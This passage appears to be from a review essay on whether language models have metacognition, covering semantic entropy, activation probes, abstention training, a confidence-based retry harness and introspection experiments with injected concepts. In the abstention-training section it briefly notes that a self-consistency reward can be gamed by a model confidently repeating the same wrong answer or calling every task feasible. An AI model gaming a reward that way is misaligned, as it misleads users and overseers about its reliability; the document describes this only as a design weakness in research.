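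Comparing longer and shorter solutions to the same question matters because long reasoning often just means the problem is hard. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 was correct in 93.3 per cent of its moderately short solutions to a set of mathematics problems, but in only 44.4 per cent of the longest tenth. Two other models, QwQ and Qwen3, were about equally accurate at every length. DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning may be a symptom of difficulty with the problem, and cutting it short might not have produced more correct answers. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested reasoning about what other people believe, DeepSeek-R1's errors also clustered among its longest responses.

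*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measures the wasted steps in a single solution. It defines a problem's difficulty for a model as the smallest number of steps after which the model can give the right answer. If a model writes 12 steps but could have answered correctly after three, the difficulty is three and the other nine steps were redundant. If those nine steps led it to a wrong final answer, they were harmful. Calculating this requires knowing the right answer, so a model deciding whether to continue needs some other signal.

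The probes show that models have some information about whether they will succeed. But a survey by Liu and colleagues reports that models' predictions of their own success, though better than chance, generally do not lead them to change strategy. The survey also cites work in which models were poor at dividing limited effort between problems and at judging whether to persist or move on.

### Is there a signal of effort?

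Carruthers and Williams count a signal as metacognitive if it represents how heavily an animal is using its executive resources and guides how much attention the animal gives a task. None of the mechanisms above clearly includes such a signal.

The effort setting represents how much reasoning a user wants, but control also requires tracking how much the model has done. The software that runs the model counts tokens and stops the model at the limit. On Shea and colleagues' definition, that count might even be a very simple metacognitive representation in the pipeline, because it registers a property of the model's processing and the software uses it for control. It would still not belong to the model. The count can affect how the model reasons before the cutoff only if the model has access to it, just as a chess clock affects a player's thinking only if the player looks at it.

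The network could have its own internal measure of how long its reasoning has become. It has to keep track of the order of the tokens, so its activations probably carry this information. The information would count as a representation only if the network used it. To show that it does, researchers would have to find a signal in the network that tracks the length of the reasoning, and show that changing this signal while leaving the text unchanged makes the network more or less likely to produce the marker that ends the reasoning.

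Even this might be unlike the effort signal of a monkey busy with a second task. A standard language model runs the same layers for every token, easy or hard, so it has no obvious equivalent of concentrating harder or being too busy. The closest might be a token limit that the model has to share between several problems, a kind of allocation the survey found models do badly.

A learned policy that responds to the question can explain most of the evidence about length without any monitoring. The policy need not come from imitating how people write. Hu and Wang cite an earlier study in which models trained by reinforcement learning matched human response times better (0.64) than models that learned by copying those models' working (0.34). But a policy that gives more tokens to questions that look difficult responds to a public cue in Hampton's sense, because another reader could judge the question's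 difficulty nearly as well.

The signal of the model's own success is a better candidate for the procedural reading, because it predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than human difficulty did. If it controlled when the model stops, the model would be using something that works like a feeling of rightness but isn't felt. A first-order theorist could still read a signal of likely success as an estimate about the problem. An effort signal would be harder to read that way, but nobody has yet shown that a language model has one.

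## Uncertainty estimated by repeated sampling

Developers can estimate how unsure a network is by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers, without finding any signal inside it. Researchers do the same to check whether a model's hedges match its consistency. If the answers differ, software outside the network can warn the user, decline the question or start another attempt.

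### Measuring disagreement

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known method of this kind in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It is designed to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on the next.

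Their software samples ten answers to a question. A second language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

−Σ p × ln p,

where the sum runs over all the groups. A high value means that the answers disagree. Another version uses the network's output probabilities instead of these shares, and performs about equally well.

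Suppose six of the ten answers are G12C, three are G12D and one is an unrelated protein. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.90 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). If nine answers are G12C and one is G12D, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.33 nats. Software with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the question in the first case and return the answer in the second.

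The result also depends on the grouping model. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The grouping model treated these compatible answers as different, so the software flagged a confabulation.

Self-consistency voting, a simpler method, returns the most common answer and uses its share of the samples as confidence. Unlike semantic entropy, it ignores how the other answers are distributed.

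| Sizes of the groups among ten answers | Share of the most common answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 6, 4 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.23 |
| Ten different answers | 10% | 2.30 |

SelfCheckGPT, another method from 2023, starts from the response that the user would see and checks whether the other samples support or contradict it.

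### How well these methods find errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones, using a measure on which chance performance is 50 per cent. Semantic entropy averaged 79 per cent across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, scored 69 per cent.

Later results are less impressive. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting errors on the same responses from four small and medium-sized models, with five extra samples per question. The table shows some of the scores for question answering.

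| Method | What it uses | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Five samples | 59–66% |
| SelfCheckGPT (two versions) | Five samples | 60–74% |
| Verbal confidence | The model's own rating | 62–68% |
| Perplexity | Output probabilities for one answer | 67–76% |
| A probe trained on right and wrong answers | Activations for one answer | 74–81% |

Li and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of questions, including multiple-choice ones, and used half as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues. Any of these differences could have lowered the score for semantic entropy. Even so, five extra answers were often less informative than the output probabilities for the original answer.

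Sampling adds more when it is combined with verbal confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. On mathematics, one confidence rating scored 71 per cent. With eight samples, the average rating scored 81 per cent, and the share of samples that gave the majority answer scored 79. The mean of these two measures scored 84 per cent with only two samples, so agreement and stated confidence must carry partly different information.

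In one of these models, agreement between samples was a weaker signal when the model reasoned at length than when it answered briefly. Del and colleagues had expected some such change, because a model reasoning at length may explore and discard alternatives that would otherwise appear as disagreement.

### Errors that repeat

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues did not design their method to catch such errors, which can come from common misconceptions in the training text. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for an error that a model repeats no matter how the question is worded.

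Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored 82 to 92 per cent on the errors that varied and 36 to 54 per cent on the repeated ones. A score below 50 means that the wrong answers looked more certain than the right ones, which can happen because right answers sometimes vary. But Tan and colleagues selected the repeated errors for their agreement across samples, so a method that measures disagreement was almost bound to fail on them.

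They found that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Probes that read the model's activations also did worse on repeated errors, scoring 75 to 86 per cent instead of 86 to 96. Asking a second model helped, because different models rarely repeat the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

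The same weakness appears on *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that many people get wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored 58 per cent there. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the models were nearly as consistent when they repeated a misconception as when they were right.

### Who is monitoring?

A psychologist could ask a person the same question ten times, with the person forgetting each occasion before the next, and then compute the entropy of the answers. The psychologist would learn how settled the person's answer was, but the person would not have monitored anything. The same is true of a network that is sampled ten times. Each run starts from the question alone, and the sampler, the grouping model and the threshold are all outside the network, which never receives the result.

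Farquhar and colleagues say their results suggest that language models are good at knowing what they don't know, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know." A simpler description is that the spread of a network's answers carries information about its reliability, which the software uses.

The software's score can also be wrong about the network. Suppose a network gives one answer 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. The true entropy is 0.50, but there is an 11 per cent chance that ten samples will all agree and the software will record an entropy of zero. That would be a mistake about how the network behaves, even if the answer were right. On Shea and colleagues' definition, the score is therefore a good candidate for a nonconceptual metarepresentation, but the software has it, not the network.

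A single run cannot compare its answer with those of other runs, as the software does. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes reasoning models that learned to state well-calibrated confidence, but warns that they may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. If one run rates G12C as 80 per cent likely and another gives G12D the same rating, at least one rating is too high, but neither run has the information to detect this.

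### Showing the network its own samples

Developers can close this gap by putting the samples in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with P(True), an earlier method that does this. The prompt lists the model's sampled answers, then its most probable answer, and ends with the question of whether that answer is true. The probability the model assigns to "True" serves as its confidence. P(True) scored 70 per cent on average, nine points below semantic entropy, although it improved with model size.

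This method does give the network evidence about its own variability. But the evidence comes as text, and the network could use it in the same way if ten other people had written the answers. Evaluating a list of suggested answers is a first-order task if the network only has to judge which of them is true.

### Predicting entropy from one run

The network may already contain the information that sampling reveals. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each of many questions and trained a probe to predict, from the activations of a single run, whether the answers' entropy would be high or low. The probe usually scored between 70 and 95 per cent. It also worked well at the last token of the question, before the network had begun to answer.

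To check what the probe had learned, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training had included no such passages. This is good evidence that the probe tracks how much the answers will vary, rather than only the topic of the question.

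Some of the probe's success has a simpler explanation. One question set contained many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers, so a probe could predict low entropy just by recognising them. The yes-or-no format would be a public cue in Hampton's sense.

Kossen and colleagues found that the probe detected errors less well than the sampling it replaced, but did not require generating extra answers. Li and colleagues compared the probe with semantic entropy computed from only five samples, and found that the probe did about as well for one model and better for the other three. As with the probes for correct answers, however, these results do not show that the network itself uses the information.

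### Training on entropy

Developers can use the spread of a network's answers to train it. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, computed the entropy of a small Llama model's answers to several thousand questions. They then trained the model to reply "I don't know the answer" when the entropy exceeded a threshold and to give its usual answer otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, the model in the sotorasib example would learn to decline when its answers split six, three and one, but not when they split nine and one. This method needs no answer key. Compared with earlier training methods, it reduced the rate of wrong answers by up to 30 per cent when the model answered in full sentences and by up to 9 per cent when it gave short answers.

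Tjandra and colleagues describe semantic entropy as "derived from introspection into the model", but software computes the score without any introspection by the network. After training on these scores, the network can decline a question in a single run, without repeated sampling. To do this on new questions, it must respond to something that predicts disagreement among its sampled answers. It could be using the internal information that the probes detect, or it could have learned to decline questions about obscure subjects.

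An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, rewarded a model separately for the confidence label on each answer. The model answered a question ten times and marked each answer "sure" or "unsure". It earned credit for "sure" if at least five of the ten answers agreed with that one, and for "unsure" otherwise. If the answers split six, three and one, the model earned credit for marking the six matching answers "sure" and the other four "unsure".

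With this reward alone, a model could earn full credit by always giving the same wrong answer and saying it was sure. An and Xu therefore added a reward for correct answers, which provides feedback from outside the model. *KnowRL* (2025) trains a model without such feedback. The model repeatedly judges whether it can do a task, and the reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority. A model that called every task feasible would earn the maximum.

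On unfamiliar trivia, two small models scored 71 and 81 with An and Xu's method, compared with 65 and 72 for models that learned from the overall entropy. The score combines answering known questions and declining unknown ones.

### A harness that decides when to try again

A reasoning model can recheck its work within a single trace, but outside software can also decide whether a finished attempt is good enough. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, built a harness, software that controls how and when a model runs, to do this. They had found that nine models' confidence ratings predicted their accuracy, but that the models did not consistently reason longer when their ratings were low.

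Before the model starts work on a problem, the harness asks how likely the model is to know how to solve it. After the model answers, the harness asks how likely the answer is to be right. Cao and colleagues call these ratings a "feeling of knowing" and a "judgment of learning", following Nelson and Narens, although the second is really confidence in an answer. A small classifier, fitted to the model's results on 100 other problems, uses both ratings to determine whether to accept the answer or have the model try again, for at most four attempts in total.

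Each new attempt gets the earlier answers, their ratings and the model's reasons for those ratings, but not the earlier working, which might tie it to a mistaken approach. If there are several attempts, a separate run reads the working and answers, but not the ratings, and chooses one of the answers.

Cao and colleagues tested the harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning. The harness raised accuracy from 48.3 to 56.9 per cent, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Making four separate attempts at every problem and combining them gave 53.7 per cent and cost nearly twice as much. The harness raised accuracy from 16 to 42 per cent on problems where the model's first confidence rating was low, but reduced it from 67 to 64 per cent where the rating was high.

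It is less clear how much the ratings themselves contributed. In a smaller test on 100 problems, the full harness got 47.0 per cent right, against 45.7 per cent when it retried problems at random with the same average number of attempts. The first figure was uncertain by about ten points either way, so the test was too imprecise to show whether choosing which problems to retry was better than retrying them at random.

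The ratings also contain little information about individual attempts. Their standard deviation was 0.27 between problems, but typically only 0.05 between attempts at the same problem. We would expect this if the model were mostly judging the problem's difficulty, as Perner suggested that animals do. A signal about how a particular attempt had gone should vary more between attempts.

The harness divides the control loop between the network, which produces the ratings, and the software, which supplies the threshold and selects the next action. Unlike semantic entropy, the harness returns the result to the network, which reads the ratings and reasons from earlier attempts before trying again. The quality of the ratings depends on the model, and only Sonnet 4.6 passed all of the checks on whether they were sensitive and well calibrated.

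### Koriat's self-consistency model

People may also judge their answers by sampling, but within a single attempt. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposed that someone choosing between two answers calls to mind a small sample of considerations, such as facts, associations and hunches. Each supports one answer. The person chooses the answer that most of them support, and is more confident the more the considerations agree. Koriat assumed a sample of about seven. People asked to list their reasons gave about three, but he thought many considerations are hard to put into words.

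If \(p\) is the share of considerations that favour the chosen answer, Koriat's measure of agreement is

1 − √(p × (1 − p)).

The consistency score is 1 when all seven samples agree, 0.65 when six do and about 0.51 when only four do. In this model, confidence estimates how likely the person is to make the same choice again. It predicts accuracy only because the answers people consistently choose are usually right.

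The model therefore predicts that people will be confident in errors they make consistently. Suppose 70 per cent of the considerations people could call to mind favour the wrong answer. A person who samples seven considerations will choose the wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. At least six of the seven will favour the wrong answer in about a third of samples, but the right answer in only 0.4 per cent. People who get the question wrong should then be more confident on average than those who get it right.

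Koriat had found this pattern in 1976, when he asked 100 people to match pairs of opposites from unfamiliar languages with English pairs. When most people chose the wrong match, they were more confident than the people who chose the right one. General-knowledge questions gave similar results. Koriat acknowledges that other models could be adapted to make the same predictions, so these results support his account but don't show that people draw samples. They do show that human confidence shares the main weakness of semantic entropy.

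There are still good reasons to call this sampling the person's own. The considerations come to mind while the person is choosing, and they determine the choice. To judge how sure they are, the person relies on the effort, conflict and time of choosing rather than reviewing the considerations one by one. These cues come from the same activity that produced the answer, as Proust's account requires, and they can immediately affect whether the person commits to the answer or keeps thinking. With semantic entropy, the extra answers play no part in producing the original one, and an engineer decides how many to collect and what to do with them.

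A reasoning model could resemble Koriat's model more closely if it tried several approaches within one trace and became more confident when they agreed. Del and colleagues found that a reasoning model's stated confidence is informative after a single trace, but they did not test whether it depends on agreement within the trace.

### Crediting the pipeline

One could reply that metacognition should be attributed to the whole system, not to the network alone. In monkeys, switching off parts of the frontal cortex impairs judgments about memory without impairing memory itself, yet nobody concludes that monkeys lack metacognition because their memory does not monitor itself. Proust's definition requires one subsystem to evaluate another. A pipeline that samples answers, measures their disagreement and declines to answer some questions seems to fit that definition, since other parts of it evaluate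 the network's answers. Liu and colleagues likewise discuss adding metacognitive modules to systems built around language models.

This reply is right that the physical boundary doesn't matter, since moving the sampler into the same program as the network would change nothing important. But we still need a reason to treat the parts as one thinker. A newspaper whose fact-checkers test every story monitors and corrects its own reporting, and we can say that the newspaper doubts a story without implying that the reporter does.

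Whether a system has procedural metacognition depends partly on how closely its parts work together. A monkey's monitoring learns from the monkey's own successes and failures and guides what it does next. Software that computes semantic entropy works the same way with any network, learns nothing from the outcome and uses a threshold that someone else chose. The harness is a better candidate because its classifier learned from the record of one particular model and its decisions affect that model's next attempt. However, the classifier stopped learning once Cao and colleagues fitted it.

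We can therefore credit some pipelines with procedural metacognition in the functional sense, though without the feelings that Proust considers central. But this does not justify crediting the network itself. Without the harness, Sonnet 4.6 can still rate its confidence, but nothing uses the ratings to decide when to try again. By contrast, a network that has learned from its own entropy when to decline to answer, as in Tjandra and colleagues, keeps that ability when the sampler is removed.

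## Experiments that could separate the readings in language models

Most results on abstention, hedging and checking fit more than one reading, because a first-order estimate and a representation of one's own uncertainty can lead to the same choices and words. Experiments can separate the readings only where the readings predict different results. Psychologists who study human confidence have the same problem and have used mathematical models to look for such cases.

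### Two models of confidence

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) describes a person who judges whether something on a screen is moving left or right. Let d be the true direction, with −1 for left and +1 for right. The person's impression, X, varies around d with standard deviation σ, and the person answers "right" if X is above zero.

In their first-order model, confidence comes from the same impression as the choice. (They use "first-order" for the source of the confidence, not for a process whose contents concern the world.) If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

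confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X| / σ²)).

With σ = 1, a person with an impression of −1 answers "left" with a confidence of 0.88, and an impression close to zero gives a confidence of about 0.5. Confidence can never fall below 0.5, because an impression that favoured "right" would have led the person to answer "right". Such a person could be unsure but could never believe that they had just made a mistake, whereas real people often notice their errors immediately.

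In the second-order model, the choice depends on one signal, X_act, and confidence depends on another, X_conf. The two have a correlation of ρ. They might come from separate pathways in the brain, or one might be a noisy copy of the other. The person also takes into account which answer they gave. After the answer "left", their confidence is

P(left | X_conf, chose left) ∝ P(left | X_conf) × P(chose left | X_conf, left).

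The sign ∝ means that one calculates the product for each direction and divides each product by the sum of the two. Suppose both signals have a standard deviation of 1 and ρ is 0.6. The person answered "left", but X_conf is +1, which favours "right".

| True direction | Its chance, given X_conf | Chance of answering "left" in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.048 |
| Right | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.093 |

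Confidence in "left" is 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.093), or 0.34, so the person thinks they have probably made a mistake. Based on X_conf alone, the chance of "left" would have been 0.12. The person's choice raises that estimate because the choice carries information from X_act that X_conf lacks.

Confidence below chance does not prove the second-order model, because it could also arise in a third model described by Fleming and Daw, in which the person keeps gathering evidence after choosing and then sees that the choice was wrong. Only the second-order model predicts that the choice itself will affect confidence. Fleming and Daw found support for this prediction in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, who asked people whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong answers better when people gave them after deciding than when they gave them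 before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports a similar gain in two further experiments.

Comparing models in this way can also count against metacognition. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* examines people's ratings of agency, or how much control they felt over what happened. The ratings depended on sensory noise, as a metacognitive account predicts, but a first-order model could produce the same pattern. The study therefore compared the full distribution of ratings that each model predicted.

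In language models, output-based confidence is first-order in Fleming and Daw's sense because it is the probability of the option the model chose. Gemma's ability to reject some of its own wrong answers on a second look goes beyond that, but it also fits the third model, since the network processed the answer again before judging it. Testing whether the choice itself affects confidence is harder than in people. A network can retrieve the activations that produced its answer, and sampling adds only randomness, so a perfect readout of those activations would gain nothing from the choice. If a model became more confident in an answer just because the transcript attributed that answer to it, the readout might be imperfect, or the model might have learned from its training text that speakers usually stand by what they have said.

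### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions that a test must meet to show that a model can detect and report its own internal states. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way that cues in the input cannot explain. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a metarepresentation of a representation the model uses for its task.

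They add the second condition because everything a network does uses its activations, including classifying a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the extra requirement to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. For example, an ordinary program might add two stored numbers. A reflective one could also find out that the computer had stored one of them as a rounded decimal, and switch to a more exact method. To meet the second condition, a language model must represent its activations in this further sense, as well as use them.

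Accurate reports cannot separate the readings. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's size passes a threshold. The rule could be reliable without monitoring the activation as such, like the weather station that displays "I'm not sure" when its thermometers disagree.

They acknowledge that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. Their experiments test weaker requirements.

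### Labels made from a model's activations

In neurofeedback, a person watches a score computed from their own brain activity and learns to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted this to language models, using sentences that described moral or immoral behaviour. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the network's activations over its tokens, measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction, and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1. The model saw a series of labelled sentences and then had to label a new one.

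Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels better as the number of examples grew. It did best with the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and worse with directions that had no obvious meaning, especially those along which the activations varied little. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

A model could also do this task without any access to its activations. If 1 seems to mean "immoral" in the examples, the model only has to judge whether the new sentence describes something immoral. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before finding the direction. The new direction was still a definite feature of the activations, but it no longer matched anything in the sentences. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

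For the directions without an obvious meaning, they trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each token before the network processes it. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, so the labels were available from the input alone and the task doesn't meet the first condition.

These results remove the evidence for access, but they do not show that models lack it. A direction fitted to random labels may capture little of the variation in the activations, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models have difficulty reporting such directions. Similar caution applies to another task that Singh and colleagues re-examined, in which models had to predict how strongly they held a belief that the prompt contradicted. For Gemma 3 27B, classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored up to 57 per cent, while the model itself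 scored 48 per cent. But the classifiers learned from about 450 examples and the model from 30. The comparison shows that the names carry information useful for the prediction, but not that the model relied on them.

### Questions about injected thoughts

Researchers can avoid the problem of input cues by changing a model's activations without changing the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) built steering vectors for concepts such as "dust" or "justice" and added them to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models while they answered a question. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one.

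At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted only cases in which the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

Lindsey required four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and this dependence must not run through the model's earlier output. It must also come from an internal representation of the state as something the model is processing, which he calls a metacognitive representation. He asked the model a yes-or-no question because of this last requirement. If researchers asked a model what it was thinking about while they strengthened the concept of love,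 it might begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because that word had become more likely. No part of the network would need to register anything about its state. The word "yes" has no such direct link to love, so he argues that, for the injected concept to lead to "yes", the network must first register that something unusual is present and then use this to answer.

He tested one simpler explanation, that the vectors make a model more likely to agree with anything. The vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answered with "no". But he says his experiments do not directly demonstrate metacognitive representations, which he calls an important limitation.

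The extra step also need not be about the network's own state. In Lindsey's experiment, "a researcher altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which they left the activations alone but put a passage in the prompt insisting that the model was obsessed with some concept. Of the five open models they tested, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms. Both also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. Gemma 3 27B reported one on 49 per cent of the prompt-only trials but on only 11 per cent of the trials with a real injection. Qwen 2.5 72B hardly ever reported an injection.

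When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they still did not reliably tell the two interventions apart. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B described 40 per cent of real injections as injections and 38 per cent as prompt manipulation. It was somewhat sensitive to the difference, because it described only 17 per cent of manipulated prompts as injections. But it described most manipulated prompts as normal, so the injections may just have been the stronger disturbance.

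Singh and colleagues could not run their test on Claude because its activations are not available outside Anthropic. In another of Lindsey's experiments, he injected a concept into Claude's activations while it read a sentence. Claude could name the concept and also copy the sentence correctly, so it could keep the concept apart from the text. General sensitivity to oddity does not explain that result, but two separate first-order processes might, one reading the text and the other completing a phrase with whichever concept was most active.

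Another experiment by Lindsey is closer to the second-order model. He put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's earlier reply and asked whether Claude had meant it. Claude usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, Claude tended to say it had meant the word. He concluded that the model compares an output with the state that came before it. On a first-order reading, the injection makes bread part of the topic, so the word no longer seems out of place.

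Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report quantities such as the activity of a single neuron, and tested the reports on both natural and altered activations. A model that is accurate only on natural values may be relying on something that usually correlates with the neuron's activity, and one that is accurate only on altered values may be detecting anomalies. Ordinary training mostly produced models that were accurate only on natural values. Accuracy on altered values improved greatly when the researchers altered the neuron during training and rewarded the model for reporting the new value. This design gives good evidence that a report depends on the state it describes, but Tang and colleagues say they aim only at first-order awareness, which needs no metacognitive representation.

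### Games borrowed from animal research

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Christopher Ackerman, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) adapts the opt-out task to test language models without using self-reports.

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt first shows how the teammate did on 50 other questions. In terms of the opt-out rule, an error carries no extra penalty, and declining is worth the teammate's chance of being right. If the teammate gets 40 per cent right, the model should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 40 per cent.

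Ackerman first recorded which factual and scientific questions each of 17 models and model settings answered correctly. He then measured how well this earlier success predicted a model's decision to answer, controlling for surface cues such as topic, question length, human difficulty ratings and, for some models, an estimate of how many graduates would know the answer. The correlation was above zero for many models but never exceeded 0.3. It reached nearly 0.5 when he used the spread of the model's probabilities over the options instead of its earlier success.

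The surface cues often predicted delegation as well as the model's own uncertainty did, and they sometimes misled the model. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at such questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what its better member would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models seldom delegated even when the teammate had always been right, so a poor score can also result from a badly placed threshold for delegating.

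In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it has answered before, without its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong and asked for a different one. To allow for answers that change by chance, Ackerman also told the model that its response had been lost and asked it to choose again. A model that changed 20 per cent of its answers after the lost-response message and 60 per cent after being told it was wrong would score (60 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 0.5. No model scored much above 0.5.

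Models could raise their scores by guessing at random, picking implausible options or giving noisier answers. Ackerman checked for each strategy, and none explained the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on either set of multiple-choice questions. He concluded that these models can anticipate what they would have said.

This ability might still not meet the second condition. Singh and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. A model can do this by working out the answer it would give and checking that answer for the property it was asked to predict. It then has information the other models lack, but every step is about the question. In the Second Chance Game, a model could likewise work out its usual answer and then avoid it, without representing the answer as its own belief.

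### Does procedural metacognition need these conditions?

Procedural metacognition does not require privileged access in the sense of information that nobody else could obtain. The input and the network's fixed weights determine its activations before any sampling, so anyone with a copy of the network could compute them. On Proust's account, the control must depend on how the activity went. A model that declines every question about obscure prizes doesn't meet this requirement, but a model that declines when two answers are nearly tied does, even if an outsider could have predicted the tie from the question. Experiments must still exclude input cues, because otherwise researchers cannot tell these two models apart.

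On Proust's account, noetic feelings are not metarepresentations, so procedural metacognition also does not need second-order computation as Singh and colleagues define it. It does not need Fleming and Daw's second signal either, because confidence in Proust's accumulator model is the margin between the two counts that settled the choice, which makes it first-order in Fleming and Daw's sense within a single trial. Negative results from Singh and colleagues therefore weaken the metarepresentational readings more than the procedural one.

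Fleming and Daw's second-order model need not involve metarepresentation either. They propose it as a description of what the system computes and leave open how it does so. The model's formula takes into account the possible states of the decision signal, which looks like representing one's own decision process, but a system that had learned which confidence to give for each combination of X_conf and choice would behave the same way.

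### How far abstention studies meet Hampton's rules

Hampton's rules for animals are a better guide to the procedural reading because they concern the control of behaviour. The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, in which models could abstain from multiple-choice questions, and Ackerman's Delegate Game easily meet the basic requirements. In both, researchers can score the answers, accuracy varies, and the model has a separate way to decline.

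The requirement that declining improve performance is harder to meet. Being able to abstain raised GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, and most of Ackerman's teams did worse than their better member alone.

Neither experiment, in its main version, rules out response competition. Ackerman also ran a version in which the model first output only its decision to answer or delegate, and was given the question again if it chose to answer. This resembles Hampton's procedure, in which monkeys had to choose before the test. The models tested this way still generally delegated more when they were uncertain, but the effect was smaller, so part of the original effect may have come from response competition.

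Both studies only partly exclude environmental cues, because a network may respond to features of the questions that nobody measured.

The rule about behavioural cues is easy to meet when a model outputs its decision as a single token, because it has no hesitation of its own to observe. The rule is harder to meet with reasoning models, which can read their own long, wavering chains of thought before they decide.

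### Three experiments on the signal

Singh and colleagues suggest three signs that a state represents the model's own processing. It should respond to all the relevant cases, other processes should use it as information about that processing, and researchers should be able to separate what it represents from the cue that activates it. For example, a supposed detector of tampering should not respond to large activations that arise naturally. The four readings predict different results in experiments based on these signs.

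Researchers could look for a direction that tracks uncertainty in one task and test whether it guides control in a task with different content and options. The uncertainty directions in Llama 3.3 70B transferred from answering to delegating, but both tasks involved the same kind of question. A stronger test would find a direction using trivia questions and check whether it also guides, for example, decisions about whether to rerun a computer program.

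Researchers could also damage the confidence signal. Fleming and Daw describe an experiment by Komura and colleagues, who switched off neurons in the pulvinar, a region deep in the brain, and found that a monkey opted out more often but judged the stimuli as well as before. In a network, researchers could block the confidence direction, as Ferrando and colleagues did with the "unknown" feature, and then measure accuracy, abstention and verbal confidence. If accuracy changes, the damage may have reached the knowledge too. If abstention gets worse but verbal confidence does not, the two rely on at least partly different signals, as they seem to in people. Researchers should also look for damage that worsens verbal confidence but not abstention, because abstention might just be the more fragile of the two.

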